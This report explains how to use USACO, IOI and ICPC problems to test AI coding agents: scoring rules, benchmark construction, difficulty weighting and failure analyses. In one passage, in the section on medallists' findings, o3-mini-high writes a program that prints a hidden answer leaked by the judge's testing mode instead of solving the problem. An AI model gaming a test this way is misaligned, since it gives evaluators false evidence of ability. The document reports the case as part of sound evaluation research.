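# Programming contests as tests of AI agents: how to run them, how to read the scores, and what they leave out

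## How programming contests work

Competitive programming is a sport in which contestants write short programs to solve puzzles within a time limit, and a computer marks them. Three contests supply most of the problems that researchers use to test AI. The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), which traces its roots to 1970, is for teams of university students. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is the yearly world championship for school students. The USA Computing Olympiad (USACO) runs online contests at several levels of difficulty and picks the American team for the IOI.

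AI scores on these problems have risen fast. In *Can Language Models Solve Olympiad Programming?* (Shi, Tang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 was the strongest model tested, and it solved 8.7% of 307 old USACO problems with one attempt at each. In August 2026, the system described in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) scored 535.4 out of 600 on that year's IOI problems, while the best human contestant scored 498.27. The two figures use different scoring rules, and interpreting either requires knowing how a contest marks a program.

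In this report, a model is a language model, which is a neural network that is trained on large amounts of text and writes text, including computer code, in reply to a prompt. An agent is a model that works in steps, for instance by writing a program, running it and using the result to decide what to do next. The scaffold is the code around the model that gives it tools, memory, retrieved texts or repeated attempts. In the general version of Ficek and colleagues' system, the scaffold collects up to 200 candidate programs from the model, submits ten dissimilar ones, feeds the scores back to the model and repeats the process up to five times.

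### From problem statement to verdict

A problem statement describes a task, often through a story (USACO problems tend to involve a farmer and his cows). It specifies the input and output formats, sets limits on time and memory, and usually includes one or two sample tests, which are small inputs with their correct answers.

In an invented example problem, a program receives a list of up to 200,000 numbers and must print the smallest difference between any two of them. One contestant's program compares every pair. Another's sorts the list first, which puts the two closest numbers next to each other, and then compares only neighbours. Both programs give the right answer on a sample of five numbers.

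The contestant sends the source code to the judge, the program that does the marking. The judge compiles the code and, if that succeeds, runs the program on a set of hidden tests. According to ICPC's *Judging Notes* (2025), each test normally gets a fresh run of the program, and the output must match the specification exactly, apart from some leniency about spaces and line breaks. A misspelt word or a leftover debugging message therefore gets the verdict "wrong answer", even if the algorithm is sound. For problems with many correct answers, the judge needs a checker, a small extra program that tests whether the output satisfies the conditions. The data set *USACO Judge* contains one for "COW Splits", a bronze problem from 2026.

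Time and memory limits account for much of the difference between contestants' results. For "Photoshoot", another bronze problem of that year, *USACO Judge* lists 2 seconds and 256 megabytes. On a list of 200,000 numbers, the pair-comparing program has about 20 billion pairs to check, which would take about 20 seconds even at a billion comparisons a second. Sorting the same list takes around 3.5 million comparisons, a small fraction of a second. Under a 2-second limit, the first program therefore gets "time limit exceeded" and the second gets "accepted". The other common verdict is "run-time error", for a program that crashes; at the ICPC this includes running out of memory.

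Time limits are stricter in some contests and programming languages than in others. The IOI accepts only C++ and sets generous limits, for example double what the expected solution needs. At USACO, C++ programs get around 2 seconds, and Java and Python programs around 4, according to the USACO Guide, an unofficial study site. ICPC contestants may use Python, but the judges promise only to have solved each problem in two of three language groups (Java or Kotlin, C or C++, and Python), so there is no guarantee that a Python solution can finish in time. An evaluator who requires a model to write Python may therefore be giving it a harder test than the human contestants took.

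An "accepted" program has passed the hidden tests, but it may still be incorrect. In rare cases, USACO's organisers have added tests after a contest, and the USACO Guide reports that solutions that had received full credit often lost some of it.

### Three scoring rules

Suppose the judge has twelve hidden tests for the closest-numbers problem, six with lists of at most 1,000 numbers and six with lists of 200,000. The slow program passes the first six and runs out of time on the rest. Its score depends on how the contest credits a program that passes only some of the tests.

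USACO gives credit for each test a program passes. A contest has three problems and 1,000 points, so each problem is worth about 333 points, split equally among its tests, excluding the samples. The slow program earns half, or 167 points. In USACO's *Final Results* (2025) for the February platinum contest, the second-listed contestant scored 796. On the second problem, that contestant's program ran out of time on 11 of 19 tests. Excluding the first test, which is the sample, it passed 7 of 18, worth 130 points. Complete solutions to the other two problems earned the remaining 667.

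The IOI gives credit per subtask, a version of the problem with easier limits on the input. If the organisers had offered 30 points for lists of up to 1,000 numbers and 70 for the full size, the slow program would get 30. The lowest result on any test sets the score for a subtask, so a single timeout on a large list loses all 70 points. Across submissions, though, the contestant keeps the best result for each subtask. In an example from the IOI rules, one program earns 30 points on the first subtask and 10 on the second, and another earns 0 and 40. The contestant gets 70, although each program alone would earn only 40. An IOI score can therefore combine points from several programs, none of which solves the whole problem.

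At the ICPC, a team gets credit for a program only if it passes every test, so a program that is too slow earns nothing. All problems count equally. Teams rank by the number of problems solved, and ties go to the team with the lower total time. For each solved problem, that total includes the minutes from the start of the contest to the accepted submission, plus 20 minutes for every earlier rejected one. For example, a team whose solution is accepted at minute 40 after two rejected submissions adds 40 + 2 × 20 = 80 minutes to its total. A team that solves the same problem on its first try at minute 75 adds only 75. Submissions that fail to compile add no penalty, and neither do failed attempts at a problem that the team never solves.

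| | USACO | IOI | ICPC World Finals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contestants | individuals | individuals | teams of three with one computer |
| Time | 4 hours online | 5 hours on each of two days | 5 hours |
| Problems | 3 | 6, three a day | 10 or more (12 in 2025) |
| Credit | per test | per subtask | full solutions only |
| Maximum | 1,000 points | 600 points | all problems solved |
| Submission that counts | the last | the best for each subtask | the first accepted |
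| Limit or cost of retrying | a worse program replaces a better one | 50 submissions per problem | 20 minutes per rejection, if the team later solves the problem |

Submission rules matter more for machines than for people. USACO scores only the last submission, a rule that xiaowuc1's contest notice on Codeforces repeats for the 2026 season, so a careless late submission is risky. At the IOI, a system can use all 50 submissions on every problem without penalty. At the ICPC, 49 rejected submissions before an accepted one would add 980 penalty minutes for that problem, more than three times the length of the contest.

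The rules also differ in how much a contestant learns from a failed submission. The IOI grading system reports the score on each subtask and the type of error on one of the failed tests, while an ICPC team learns only the verdict. When Ficek and colleagues fed results back to their models, the models stopped improving sooner on ICPC problems than on IOI problems. The researchers suggest this is because ICPC feedback is less detailed.

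Researchers who build a benchmark from contest problems can change the scoring. Shi and colleagues took their problems from USACO but dropped its partial credit, so a solution counts only if it passes every hidden test within the limits. Their main measure is pass@1, the chance that one sampled solution is accepted, averaged over the problems. Without partial credit, the contestant with 796 points solved two problems out of three. GPT-4's 8.7% is also a share of problems fully solved, and is not equivalent to 87 points out of 1,000.

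### Divisions, qualification and medals

AI papers often describe results with the labels that contests use to sort people, such as "platinum level" or "gold medal".

USACO has four divisions: bronze, silver, gold and platinum. Everyone starts in bronze. According to the USACO Guide, the organisers set a cutoff score for promotion from each division after each contest, based on how hard the problems were. Contestants who reach the cutoff move up to the next division for the following contest. Those with a perfect score are promoted during the contest and may start the next division's problems in the same four-day window, with a new timer.

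Until recently, promotion to platinum was permanent. For the 2025–26 season, USACO moved almost everyone in platinum back to gold, except its 2025 IOI finalists and some comparable former finalists. It also began requiring a certified score for promotion from gold to platinum, which contestants could get only by starting within 15 minutes of the problems' release at noon Eastern time on the Saturday. The gold division became tougher because, as a student quoted in *STEM Spotlight* in the Californian school newspaper Harker Aquila pointed out, younger gold contestants now had to compete with platinum students. A model's standing among "gold contestants" could therefore drop between 2025 and 2026 even if the model did not change.

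USACO also changed how it selects the US team for the IOI. It held three online contests in January and February 2026, then a supervised, invitation-only US Open on 28 March. American students generally needed at least two certified scores to be invited. USACO chose finalists mainly on their US Open results. The finalists attended a training camp in late May, where the coaches were to select the IOI team of four. USACO described the season as transitional and may adjust the divisions again, which is a good reason to include the year in any claim about platinum contestants.

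In the ICPC, university teams advance from local contests and qualifiers to regional contests, then to nine regional championships, and the best reach the World Finals. In the 2025–26 cycle, ICPC counted 35,480 teams from 3,148 institutions, and the final had places for up to 140 universities, or about one team in 250. The field is very strong, but it isn't simply the 140 best teams in the world, because each university can send only one team and nobody who has competed in two previous finals may join a qualifying team.

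Medals are much scarcer at the ICPC than at the IOI. About half of IOI contestants receive a medal: a twelfth get gold, a sixth silver and a quarter bronze. At the ICPC World Finals, only the top four teams get gold. In 2025, silver went to places 5 to 8 and bronze to places 9 to 12, as Ficek and colleagues note. The 2026 rules extend silver to 10th place and bronze to 20th, so a system that matches the 15th-placed team would earn a bronze-medal result under the 2026 rules but no medal under the 2025 rules.

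Codeforces, a website that holds frequent contests, sorts people by rating instead. A rating is a number that rises and falls with a contestant's results against other rated people. Codeforces labels many of its rounds Div. 1 to Div. 4, from hardest to easiest, and a contestant's current rating determines which rounds count towards it. The Japanese site AtCoder has a similar system, with rating ranges that overlap widely. *Changes to ARC in 2026* (atcoder_official, 2026) announced that the three tiers of AtCoder Regular Contest count for people rated 1600–2999, 1200–2799 and 800–2399, so someone rated 2000 fits all three. Divisions are therefore looser on these sites than at USACO, where a contestant belongs to one division at a time and is not demoted after a bad contest.

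Ratings also give a rough common scale for problem difficulty. The table shows the USACO Guide's estimates next to the skills that Shi and colleagues list for each USACO division. According to the Guide, these estimates are very rough, partly because Codeforces rewards speed, with five to eight problems in a typical round of two or three hours.

| USACO division | Skills | Codeforces rating of comparable problems |
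|---|---|---|
| Bronze | simulation, complete search, sorting, greedy methods | 900–1500 |
| Silver | binary search, comparators, graphs, trees, floodfill, prefix sums, bitwise operators | 1200–1900 |
| Gold | dynamic programming, disjoint set union, spanning trees, Euler tour, combinatorics | 1500–2200 |
| Platinum | segment tree, range queries, binary jumping, sweep line, convex hull, flows | 1900 and above |

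Complete search, on the bronze list, means trying every possibility, as the slow program above did. Prefix sums are stored running totals, which save adding up the same numbers repeatedly. Dynamic programming builds the answer to a large problem from stored answers to smaller ones, and a segment tree arranges a long list so that a program can answer questions about any stretch of it without rereading the whole stretch. The lists get more technical in the higher divisions, but a contestant can't pass by memorising them. Bronze problems require no formal knowledge of algorithms, and Shi and colleagues observe that even in the higher divisions a solution rarely follows directly from a well-known algorithm.

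## Deciding what the test is for: the skills a contest problem demands

To solve a contest problem, a contestant has to read the statement correctly, find a method, judge whether it is fast enough, write it without bugs and account for edge cases. The judge returns one verdict for all of these steps. The hardest step varies widely between problems, so an evaluator should decide early which abilities to test and pick problems that demand them.

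### Two worked problems

"The Lost Cow", a bronze problem from 2017, is mostly a test of careful reading. Farmer John is at position x on a straight road, and his cow Bessie is at position y. He walks to x + 1, then x − 2, then x + 4 and so on, switching sides and doubling the distance from x each time, until he meets her. The program must print the total distance he walks. If John starts at 3 and Bessie is at 6, he walks 1 unit to 4, 3 units back to 1, and then 5 units towards 7 before he meets her at 6, so the answer is 1 + 3 + 5 = 9.

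It is easy to miss that the distances 1, 2 and 4 are measured from John's starting point, not his current position. USACO's official solution simulates the walk one leg at a time and returns him to the start after each leg that misses the cow, for a total of 2 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 3 = 9. A program that measures each leg from his current position sends him to 4, 2 and 6 and prints 7. Speed is not a problem because the legs double in length. Choe, Kashyap and colleagues show in *USACO Bronze 2017 Open* that the work grows only with the logarithm of the distance, so finding a cow a million units away takes little more than 20 legs.

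BJTU's *Static Range Sum Queries*, from the online judge of Beijing Jiaotong University, is the opposite kind of problem: anyone can understand it at once. The program receives up to 200,000 numbers and up to 200,000 questions, each asking for the sum of the numbers from position a to position b. It has one second. The obvious program adds up the stretch afresh for every question. If every stretch covers nearly the whole list, that means about 200,000 × 200,000 = 4 × 10¹⁰ additions. The editorial for AtCoder's *Library Book Survey on the Bookshelf*, a problem of the same size, puts the usual ceiling at around 10⁸ operations, so the obvious program is some 400 times too slow. (AtCoder credits that editorial to a language model, Qwen3-Coder-480B.)

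The remedy is prefix sums, the stored running totals from USACO's silver division. USACO Guide's *Introduction to Prefix Sums* uses the list 1, 6, 4, 2, 5, 3. Its running totals, starting from zero, are 0, 1, 7, 11, 13, 18 and 21. To add up positions 2 to 5, the program subtracts the total after one number from the total after five: 18 − 1 = 17, which equals 6 + 4 + 2 + 5. Each question now takes one subtraction, however long the stretch. At full size, the program needs about 200,000 additions to build the totals and 200,000 subtractions to answer the questions, or 4 × 10⁵ steps.

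Both methods give correct sums, so only hidden tests with long lists and long stretches can separate them. A smaller difficulty is integer overflow. Each number can be as large as a billion, so a sum can reach 2 × 10¹⁴, but a standard 32-bit integer in C++ holds at most about 2.1 billion. A contestant who finds prefix sums but overlooks the overflow gets "wrong answer".

An evaluator can therefore use problems with small inputs, like "The Lost Cow", to test whether a model follows a fiddly specification exactly. Testing whether it looks for an efficient method requires large inputs and a tight time limit, as in the range-sum problem.

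### The case for contests

Early tests of code-writing models were much easier than contests. HumanEval and MBPP, both from 2021, consist of short, self-contained exercises. By 2024 both had saturated, meaning that the best models scored too high to be told apart. Shi and colleagues put solve rates above 90%. Some researchers had already moved to contest problems. APPS, also from 2021, drew on sites such as Codeforces and LeetCode. The next step was DeepMind's AlphaCode in 2022, which generated huge numbers of programs, filtered them and matched the median human in simulated contests (Jha and Jha, 2026, *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?*).

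People usually give four reasons for using contests as tests. Organisers write new problems every season, so a model can't simply recall the solutions. A judge marks every program by the same rule, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The problems range from beginners' exercises to ones that almost no one solves. Humans have also sat the same tests, so a model's score can be compared with theirs.

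A contest problem can be new and still be solvable with familiar techniques. The LiveCodeBench benchmark collects recent contest problems with their release dates so that evaluators can choose ones newer than a model's training data. Its sixth version covers May 2023 to April 2025. Two papers from June 2026 treat much of it as saturated. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* places leading agents at or near the ceiling, although it cites an official score for only one of its six agents (Kimi K2.5, at 85.0%). In *BenchEvolver*, 57 of 80 hard problems were saturated for the strongest models.

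*BenchEvolver* then had models rewrite saturated problems into harder variants. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 83.7% of the hard originals but only 23.2% of their variants. On medium problems, its score fell from 95.7% to 57.1%. *BenchEvolver* kept only variants that passed a difficulty filter, so some of the drop was by design, and the drop doesn't prove that the model had memorised the originals. The experiment does show that even the best model tested still had room to improve, since GPT-5.5 had the top score on a combined set of 91 rewritten and original problems with 62.6%.

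Objective grading is the strongest of the four arguments, provided that the hidden tests are good. Its weakness is that a verdict doesn't show why a program failed. In a tutoring experiment, Shi and colleagues chose 15 problems that neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4 had ever solved. A person who knew the solution pointed out mistakes in general terms, without naming the right algorithm or the faulty line. With this help, GPT-4 solved 13 of the 15 and GPT-3.5 solved none, so GPT-4 had been much closer to a solution even though both models had scored zero.

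*Idea First, Code Later* (Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure that distance. The study gave 19 models 83 problems from regional ICPC contests and from exams in a competitive programming course at the National University of Singapore. Each model worked under three conditions: from the problem alone, with an editorial (an explanation of the solution) that it had first written itself, and with an expert's editorial. GPT-5, the strongest model, solved 67.5% of the problems alone, 68.7% with its own editorial and 83.1% with the expert's. It failed 27 problems alone and 14 with the expert's editorial, so about half of its failures came from not finding the method. Across all 19 models, the expert's editorial raised the average from 23.2% to 37.7%.

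Turning a known method into working code is probably not the only cause of the remaining failures, although Hadhoud and colleagues attribute them to this implementation step. Expert editorials are terse and assume knowledge of the field, so a model still has to fill in gaps. DeepSeek R1 did no better with the expert's editorials (43.4%) than with its own (45.8%), which is hard to explain if the expert text removed every difficulty except the coding.

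Difficulty grades match model results reasonably well. In 2024, GPT-4 solved 19.1% of bronze problems, 3.1% of silver, 0.2% of gold and no platinum problems. But the grades describe what is hard for people, and a raw pass rate can mislead when topics differ in difficulty. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model, solved 75% of problems on "two pointers", a technique that moves two markers along a list, but only 37% of those on segment trees. The segment-tree problems were far harder, with an average rating of 2629 against 1777. After adjusting for difficulty, the paper rates the model at 2495 on segment trees and 1923 on two pointers, so the model was stronger on segment trees despite its lower pass rate there.

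Human results make a score much easier to interpret. Shi and colleagues estimate from past results that the average human solves about 36% of their 307 problems, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4. But no group of people scored 36% on that set. USACO contestants attempt only the problems in their own division, so the average combines results from bronze beginners and platinum experts.

These arguments support using contests to test whether an agent can turn a complete, self-contained specification into a correct and fast program. They give little support to claims about jobs in which someone first has to work out what the program should do.

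### How GPT-4 failed in 2024

Of GPT-4's attempts at the USACO problems, 44% ended in "wrong answer" and 38% in "time limit exceeded". Another 10% crashed, and about 1% had faulty syntax or formatting. These add up to less than 100%, so they appear to be shares of all attempts rather than of the failures alone. The weaker GPT-3.5 had 77% wrong answers and only 7% timeouts. A plausible explanation is that GPT-4 more often found a correct method that was too slow for large inputs, like the repeated adding in the range-sum problem. The verdicts can't confirm this, since a program that runs out of time may also be wrong. The prompt also required Python, which may account for some of the timeouts.

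Shi and colleagues looked more closely at five of GPT-4's failures on bronze problems and attributed three to misunderstanding the problem. In one, GPT-4 had to turn a string into "MOO" and changed letters without getting any closer. In another, it counted the "leaders" in a list without following the definition in the statement. Of the other two failures, one came from a blank line in the input that the program didn't handle, and the other from a needlessly elaborate method where sorting would have worked.

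The third misunderstanding was of "The Lost Cow". GPT-4's published program begins with a comment that correctly restates the problem, in which John moves to x + 1, then to x − 2, then to x + 4. A few lines later, its plan turns these positions into steps, "first adding 1, then subtracting 2", and the code adds each step to John's current position. The error therefore arose between the restatement and the plan. GPT-4 wrote a correct program once a tutor told it to count from the initial position. The tutors' instructions forbade explaining the misunderstanding, and this hint comes close to doing that, so the score of 13 problems solved out of 15 may overstate GPT-4's ability somewhat.

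### What medallists found in 2025

Zheng and colleagues, whose team included medallists from international olympiads, made a more systematic diagnosis. They collected 584 problems, mostly from Codeforces, the ICPC, and the IOI and its national qualifiers, and had experts label each one by topic. They also sorted the problems by what makes them hard.

| Kind of problem | What it demands | Example | Typical topics |
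|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-heavy | knowing a technique and coding it without mistakes | finding the fewest bit flips that make one binary string appear inside another, using a fast Fourier transform | segment trees, graphs, implementation |
| Logic-heavy | a long derivation, step by step | counting the ways to divide numbers into groups with a limited total spread | combinatorics, number theory, dynamic programming |
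| Observation-heavy | one insight, after which the code is short | deciding who wins a colouring game | greedy methods, game theory, case work |

In the colouring game, Alice and Bob take turns on a row of up to 500,000 red and blue cells. Alice paints two neighbouring cells white, at least one of them red. Bob does the same with at least one blue. Whoever can't move loses. If one colour has more cells, the player with that colour can always win. If the colours are tied, only the stretches of alternating red and blue matter, and a contestant can compute a value for each length of stretch by brute force. The insight is to print those values for small cases and notice that they repeat every 34 lengths from length 100 on. The program then fits in about twenty lines.

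Zheng and colleagues tested 20 models, with one attempt at each problem and no tools. None solved any problem in the hard tier (Codeforces rating above 3000). The best model, o4-mini-high, solved 53.5% of the medium tier (above 2000 and up to 3000) and 83.1% of the easy tier. Models did comparatively well on knowledge-heavy and logic-heavy topics. Most fell below a rating of 1500 on game theory, greedy algorithms and similar topics. All the models did poorly on case work, in which the solver has to handle many special situations, often because they missed edge cases.

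These categories are somewhat imprecise. The study classes binary search as observation-heavy in its table of topics but as logic-heavy in its discussion of results. Some topics also contain few problems (game theory has only 27), so the exact ratings are less reliable than the overall pattern.

Zheng and colleagues also compared two pairs of models that differed mainly in whether they reasoned at length before answering. Reasoning at length raised DeepSeek's rating in combinatorics by nearly 1,400 points. In game theory, it made little difference to DeepSeek's rating and slightly lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. The researchers left open whether this way of reasoning is inherently limited on such problems or whether models could overcome the difficulty by reasoning better.

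The experts examined, line by line, 125 rejected submissions from o3-mini, another OpenAI model, and 125 from humans with similar ratings. The model's submissions contained 34 more errors in the logic of the algorithm and 25 fewer in its implementation. A model that implements algorithms better than humans with the same rating must be worse at something else, and o3-mini was worse at working out the algorithm. This is consistent with Hadhoud and colleagues' finding that models fail even when they have the method, because a model can make fewer implementation errors than people and still make many.

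Compared with the humans, o3-mini had 45 more submissions that failed the sample tests printed in the problem statement. This difference reflects the set-up more than the model, because the humans could run their programs on the samples before submitting and the model could not.

o3-mini-high did worst on interactive problems, in which the program has to ask the judge questions and work out a hidden object from the answers. For one such problem, from the 2025 ICPC Asia Pacific Championship, the model wrote a program that printed the hidden answer if it appeared in the input, as it does in a special testing mode, and otherwise printed a guess. This trick earns no credit in a real contest, but an evaluator whose judge leaks the answer would record a success.

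### Failures by type of algorithm

In June 2026, Jha and Jha published a taxonomy that classifies problems by topic and difficulty. They tested GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 315 Codeforces problems, 15 for each combination of seven topics and three difficulty tiers. The table shows the percentages solved when the models had to write a plan and a proof before the code.

| Topic | GPT-4o, all tiers | Claude Sonnet 4.6, all tiers | GPT-4o, hard | Claude Sonnet 4.6, hard |
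|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic programming | 35.6 | 60.0 | 0 | 20 |
| Graphs | 33.3 | 64.4 | 13 | 47 |
| Greedy | 28.9 | 64.4 | 13 | 33 |
| Binary search | 40.0 | 60.0 | 0 | 27 |
| Mathematics | 35.6 | 62.2 | 13 | 20 |
| Data structures | 42.2 | 68.9 | 13 | 33 |
| Implementation | 42.2 | 64.4 | 13 | 20 |

Jha and Jha's numbers don't support their conclusion that performance varies strongly with the type of algorithm. Each topic has 45 problems, and Claude's best and worst topics are only four problems apart (31 solved against 27). For GPT-4o the gap is six. With samples this small, luck alone typically moves a count by about three problems in either direction. In the hard columns, one problem changes the score by almost 7 percentage points. The topics also overlap, because a problem with several tags was assigned to the first matching topic on the list, so anything tagged both "dynamic programming"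 and "greedy" counts as dynamic programming.

Both models solved a smaller share of problems as difficulty rose. Claude solved 91.4% of easy problems, 70.5% of medium ones and 28.6% of hard ones, while GPT-4o solved 61.9%, 39.0% and 9.5%. "Hard" starts at a rating of 1901 here, so much of this tier would count as easy or medium in LiveCodeBench Pro.

The breakdown by verdict is very different from GPT-4's in 2024. Wrong answers made up 183 of GPT-4o's 199 failures and 80 of Claude's 115, and only one program from either model ran out of time. The near absence of timeouts doesn't show that these models had learned to write fast programs, because Jha and Jha ran each program on at most three public tests, with five seconds for each, and such tests are usually small. The slow range-sum program would probably have passed them too. Jha and Jha acknowledge the limits of these tests, and also that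 the problems are older than both models' training cutoffs, so the models may have seen the solutions.

A limit of 2,048 tokens (word fragments) for the plan, proof and code together also lowered the models' scores. When Claude had to write the plan and proof first, its compile errors rose from 9 to 31, and at least some of those programs were cut off. GPT-4o dropped from 145 solved problems to 116 under the same instruction. Hadhoud and colleagues saw a smaller drop in OpenAI's o3, from 51.8% to 45.8%, when it had to write an editorial first. Asking for a written explanation can change the score, so an evaluator who does this to diagnose failures should also run the test without it.

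### Weaknesses that later models have lost

Misreading the problem seems to have become rare within a year or so of GPT-4 misreading the cow problem. Hadhoud and colleagues had an IOI medallist read 22 editorials that GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 wrote for the 11 problems of one exam. Only one editorial got crucial details wrong, because DeepSeek R1 invented a condition that wasn't in the statement. Seven described a wrong or overly slow algorithm, and none of those led to an accepted program, while 12 of the 15 correct ones did. This evidence comes from one reader and one exam, but one misreading in 22 editorials is a much lower rate than three in five bronze problems.

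Timeouts have also become less common, at least among strong models. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (October 2026) classifies failures across 1.35 million graded tests. Gemini-3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash rarely ran out of time, and most of their failures were wrong answers and crashes. For two smaller, older models, Gemma-3-12B and 27B, timeouts made up 60–70% of failures on problems that have a fast solution. These figures count tests rather than programs, so a program that crashes on every input is counted once for each test.

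The zero on the hardest problems did not last either. A little over a year after LiveCodeBench Pro appeared, Ficek and colleagues' system outscored every human at the 2026 IOI. The two results are not directly comparable, because that system had special training and many attempts at each problem, while Zheng and colleagues allowed only one attempt in LiveCodeBench Pro. Still, the claim that AI cannot solve olympiad problems at the top of the human range is out of date.

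The evidence for observation-heavy problems is thinner and comes from *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal NetEase. The testers used a game-theory problem from a Codeforces round of 21 November 2026, after the training cutoffs of the models they tested. Two players hold pieces of various sizes and take turns ramming one of their own into one of the opponent's. The smaller piece is removed, or both are if they are equal, and the program must determine who wins with best play. Of 519 contestants, only the winner of the round solved it, almost 110 minutes in. GPT-6.2 Astra returned a program after 12 and a half minutes and Gemini 4 Neon after 15 and a half. Both had found the same key idea, which is to compare the players' largest pieces, then how many of that size each has, and look further only if both are tied.

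The human winner had six other problems to work on, so the times aren't comparable. The testers judged the programs on their own computer, not on Codeforces. They found no errors in 10,000 small cases with known answers, and the two programs agreed with each other on six large inputs. That is good evidence that the idea is correct, but weaker evidence that Codeforces would have accepted the code. One problem can't establish that models are now as good at game theory as at segment trees, but it suggests that the weakness of 2025 was something models could overcome rather than a fixed limit of reasoning at length.

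Claude Opus 5.5 took the same test with its tools switched off. After seven and a half minutes and about 44,000 tokens of thought, more than twenty times what Jha and Jha allowed for an entire answer, it returned no solution, only a command to write and run a brute-force program that would check its conjecture on the sample cases. A human expert would approach the colouring game the same way, by computing small cases and then looking for the pattern. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon could run commands, so the comparison between the three models isn't fair, but it does show that the same problem can test two different skills. A model with tools can find the insight by experiment, while one without them has to reach it by reasoning alone and trust it enough to submit.

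## Assembling the problems: difficulty mix and hidden tests

After deciding which abilities to test, an evaluator has to choose the problems and, for each one, hidden tests that separate correct programs from incorrect ones. Both choices can shift a score by tens of percentage points without any change in the model. The 2024 USACO benchmark is a good example because Shi and colleagues published both how they built it and the results for each division.

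### The USACO benchmark

Shi and colleagues collected 484 problems from USACO contests held between 2011 and 2023. A script extracted the statements and the time and memory limits, and the researchers checked the limits by hand against solutions that were fast enough and others that were too slow. They kept the 307 problems that had a full official analysis, because they also wanted to let GPT-4 look up solutions to similar problems. Each problem has up to two sample tests, 10 to 17 hidden tests, and a reference solution in Python. Most problems had no existing Python solution, so GPT-4 translated the official code, and the researchers confirmed that every reference solution passed the hidden tests within the limits.

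The benchmark has almost six times as many bronze problems as platinum ones, a mix that nobody chose, even though a USACO contest has three problems in each division.

| Division | Problems | GPT-4, pass@1 | Average number solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bronze | 123 | 19.1% | 23.5 |
| Silver | 100 | 3.1% | 3.1 |
| Gold | 63 | 0.16% | 0.1 |
| Platinum | 21 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 307 | 8.7% | 26.7 |

The 8.7% is the average of the four division rates, weighted by the number of problems: (123 × 19.11 + 100 × 3.10 + 63 × 0.16 + 21 × 0) / 307 = 8.7. The numbers of problems solved are fractions because pass@1 averages over repeated samples. For example, GPT-4 solved an average of 0.1 of the 63 gold problems per round, or about one every ten rounds.

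Bronze problems account for 88% of what GPT-4 solved, so its overall score mostly reflects its performance on bronze. Three weaker models, GPT-3.5 and two small open models, solved nothing above bronze, so 184 of the 307 problems did not distinguish these models from one another.

### What the mix does to the headline

Suppose a system solves every bronze and silver problem and nothing else. It scores 223/307 = 72.6% on this benchmark, but would score 50% if each division counted equally. If the system improves until it also solves every gold problem, its score rises to 286/307 = 93.2%. A reader could easily conclude that the benchmark is saturated, although the system still can't solve any problem in the top division.

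The weighting can determine which of two systems scores higher. In this invented example, system A does well on easy problems and system B solves some hard ones.

| | Bronze (123) | Silver (100) | Gold (63) | Platinum (21) | Each problem equal | Each division equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 111 | 60 | 6 | 0 | 57.7% | 39.9% |
| System B | 86 | 50 | 22 | 4 | 52.8% | 43.5% |

Neither weighting is the correct one. If problems count equally, bronze makes up 40% of the total only because many bronze problems had analyses. Counting divisions equally makes one platinum problem worth almost six bronze ones, so a lucky platinum solution adds 1.2 percentage points to the score instead of 0.3. It also lowers GPT-4's score from 8.7% to 5.6%. An evaluator should choose the weighting before the run and publish each division's result and number of problems, so that readers can apply the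 weights that suit their purpose.

### How newer sets choose their problems

Later benchmarks have moved towards harder contests. *AetherCode* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has 456 problems from national and international olympiads and ICPC-style contests held between January 2024 and May 2025. It excludes websites such as Codeforces, partly because their short rounds leave little room for problems that need a long program.

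The four difficulty levels are based on expert judgement and contest results. There are 159 easy, 145 medium, 132 hard and 20 extreme problems. A problem is "extreme" if no contestant solved it during the contest. The best model tested, o4-mini-high, solved 65.3% of the easy problems, 32.1% of the medium, 8.0% of the hard and 3.8% of the extreme, or 35.5% overall. If the four levels had equal weight, its score would be 27.3%.

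The extreme level is a less reliable measure than its name suggests. A problem can go unsolved because it is very hard or because the contestants ran out of time before they reached it. The level also has only 20 problems. Each model had four attempts at each one, so 3.8% corresponds to three accepted programs out of 80. Gemini 2.5 Pro had two, and every other model had none.

ICPC-Eval (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) has 118 problems from 11 recent ICPC contests. According to *CP-Agent* (2026), the builders started with 139 and removed interactive problems and those that depend on a figure or have no official solution. They removed these for practical reasons, but doing so affects the set's difficulty. In the medallists' study of 2025, o3-mini-high did worst on interactive problems, so a set without them does not test a known weakness.

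Hadhoud and colleagues ranked the problems in each of their seven contests by the share of human teams that solved them, then split each contest into thirds by difficulty. GPT-5 solved 92.3% of the easiest third, 75.0% of the middle third and 37.9% of the hardest. This method needs no expert opinion and works for any contest with a public scoreboard. But the thirds are relative to each contest, so an "easy" problem from a strong regional contest may be harder than a "hard" one from a university course exam.

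Ficek and colleagues provide the best recent evidence on which of these sets can still distinguish between current models. In September 2026, they ran a group of open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on three sets, with one attempt per problem. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | IOI 2025 (share of points) | ICPC World Finals 2025 (share of problems) | LiveCodeBench Pro (share of problems) |
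|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 66.0% | 65.7% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 56.8% | 69.6% | 78.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.3% | 65.8% | 69.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 45.5% | 54.0% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 40.8% | 32.0% | 58.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 40.7% | 45.8% | 66.4% |

All three sets still separate these models. LiveCodeBench Pro has the least room left for improvement. In 2025 the best model solved 53% of its medium problems and none of its hard ones, while an open model now solves five problems in six. The IOI and ICPC sets have more room, but each is a single contest. The ICPC final has 12 problems, so the gap of four percentage points between DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 is less than half a problem, and one geometry problem more or fewer could have changed their order. The two models rank in the opposite order at the IOI.

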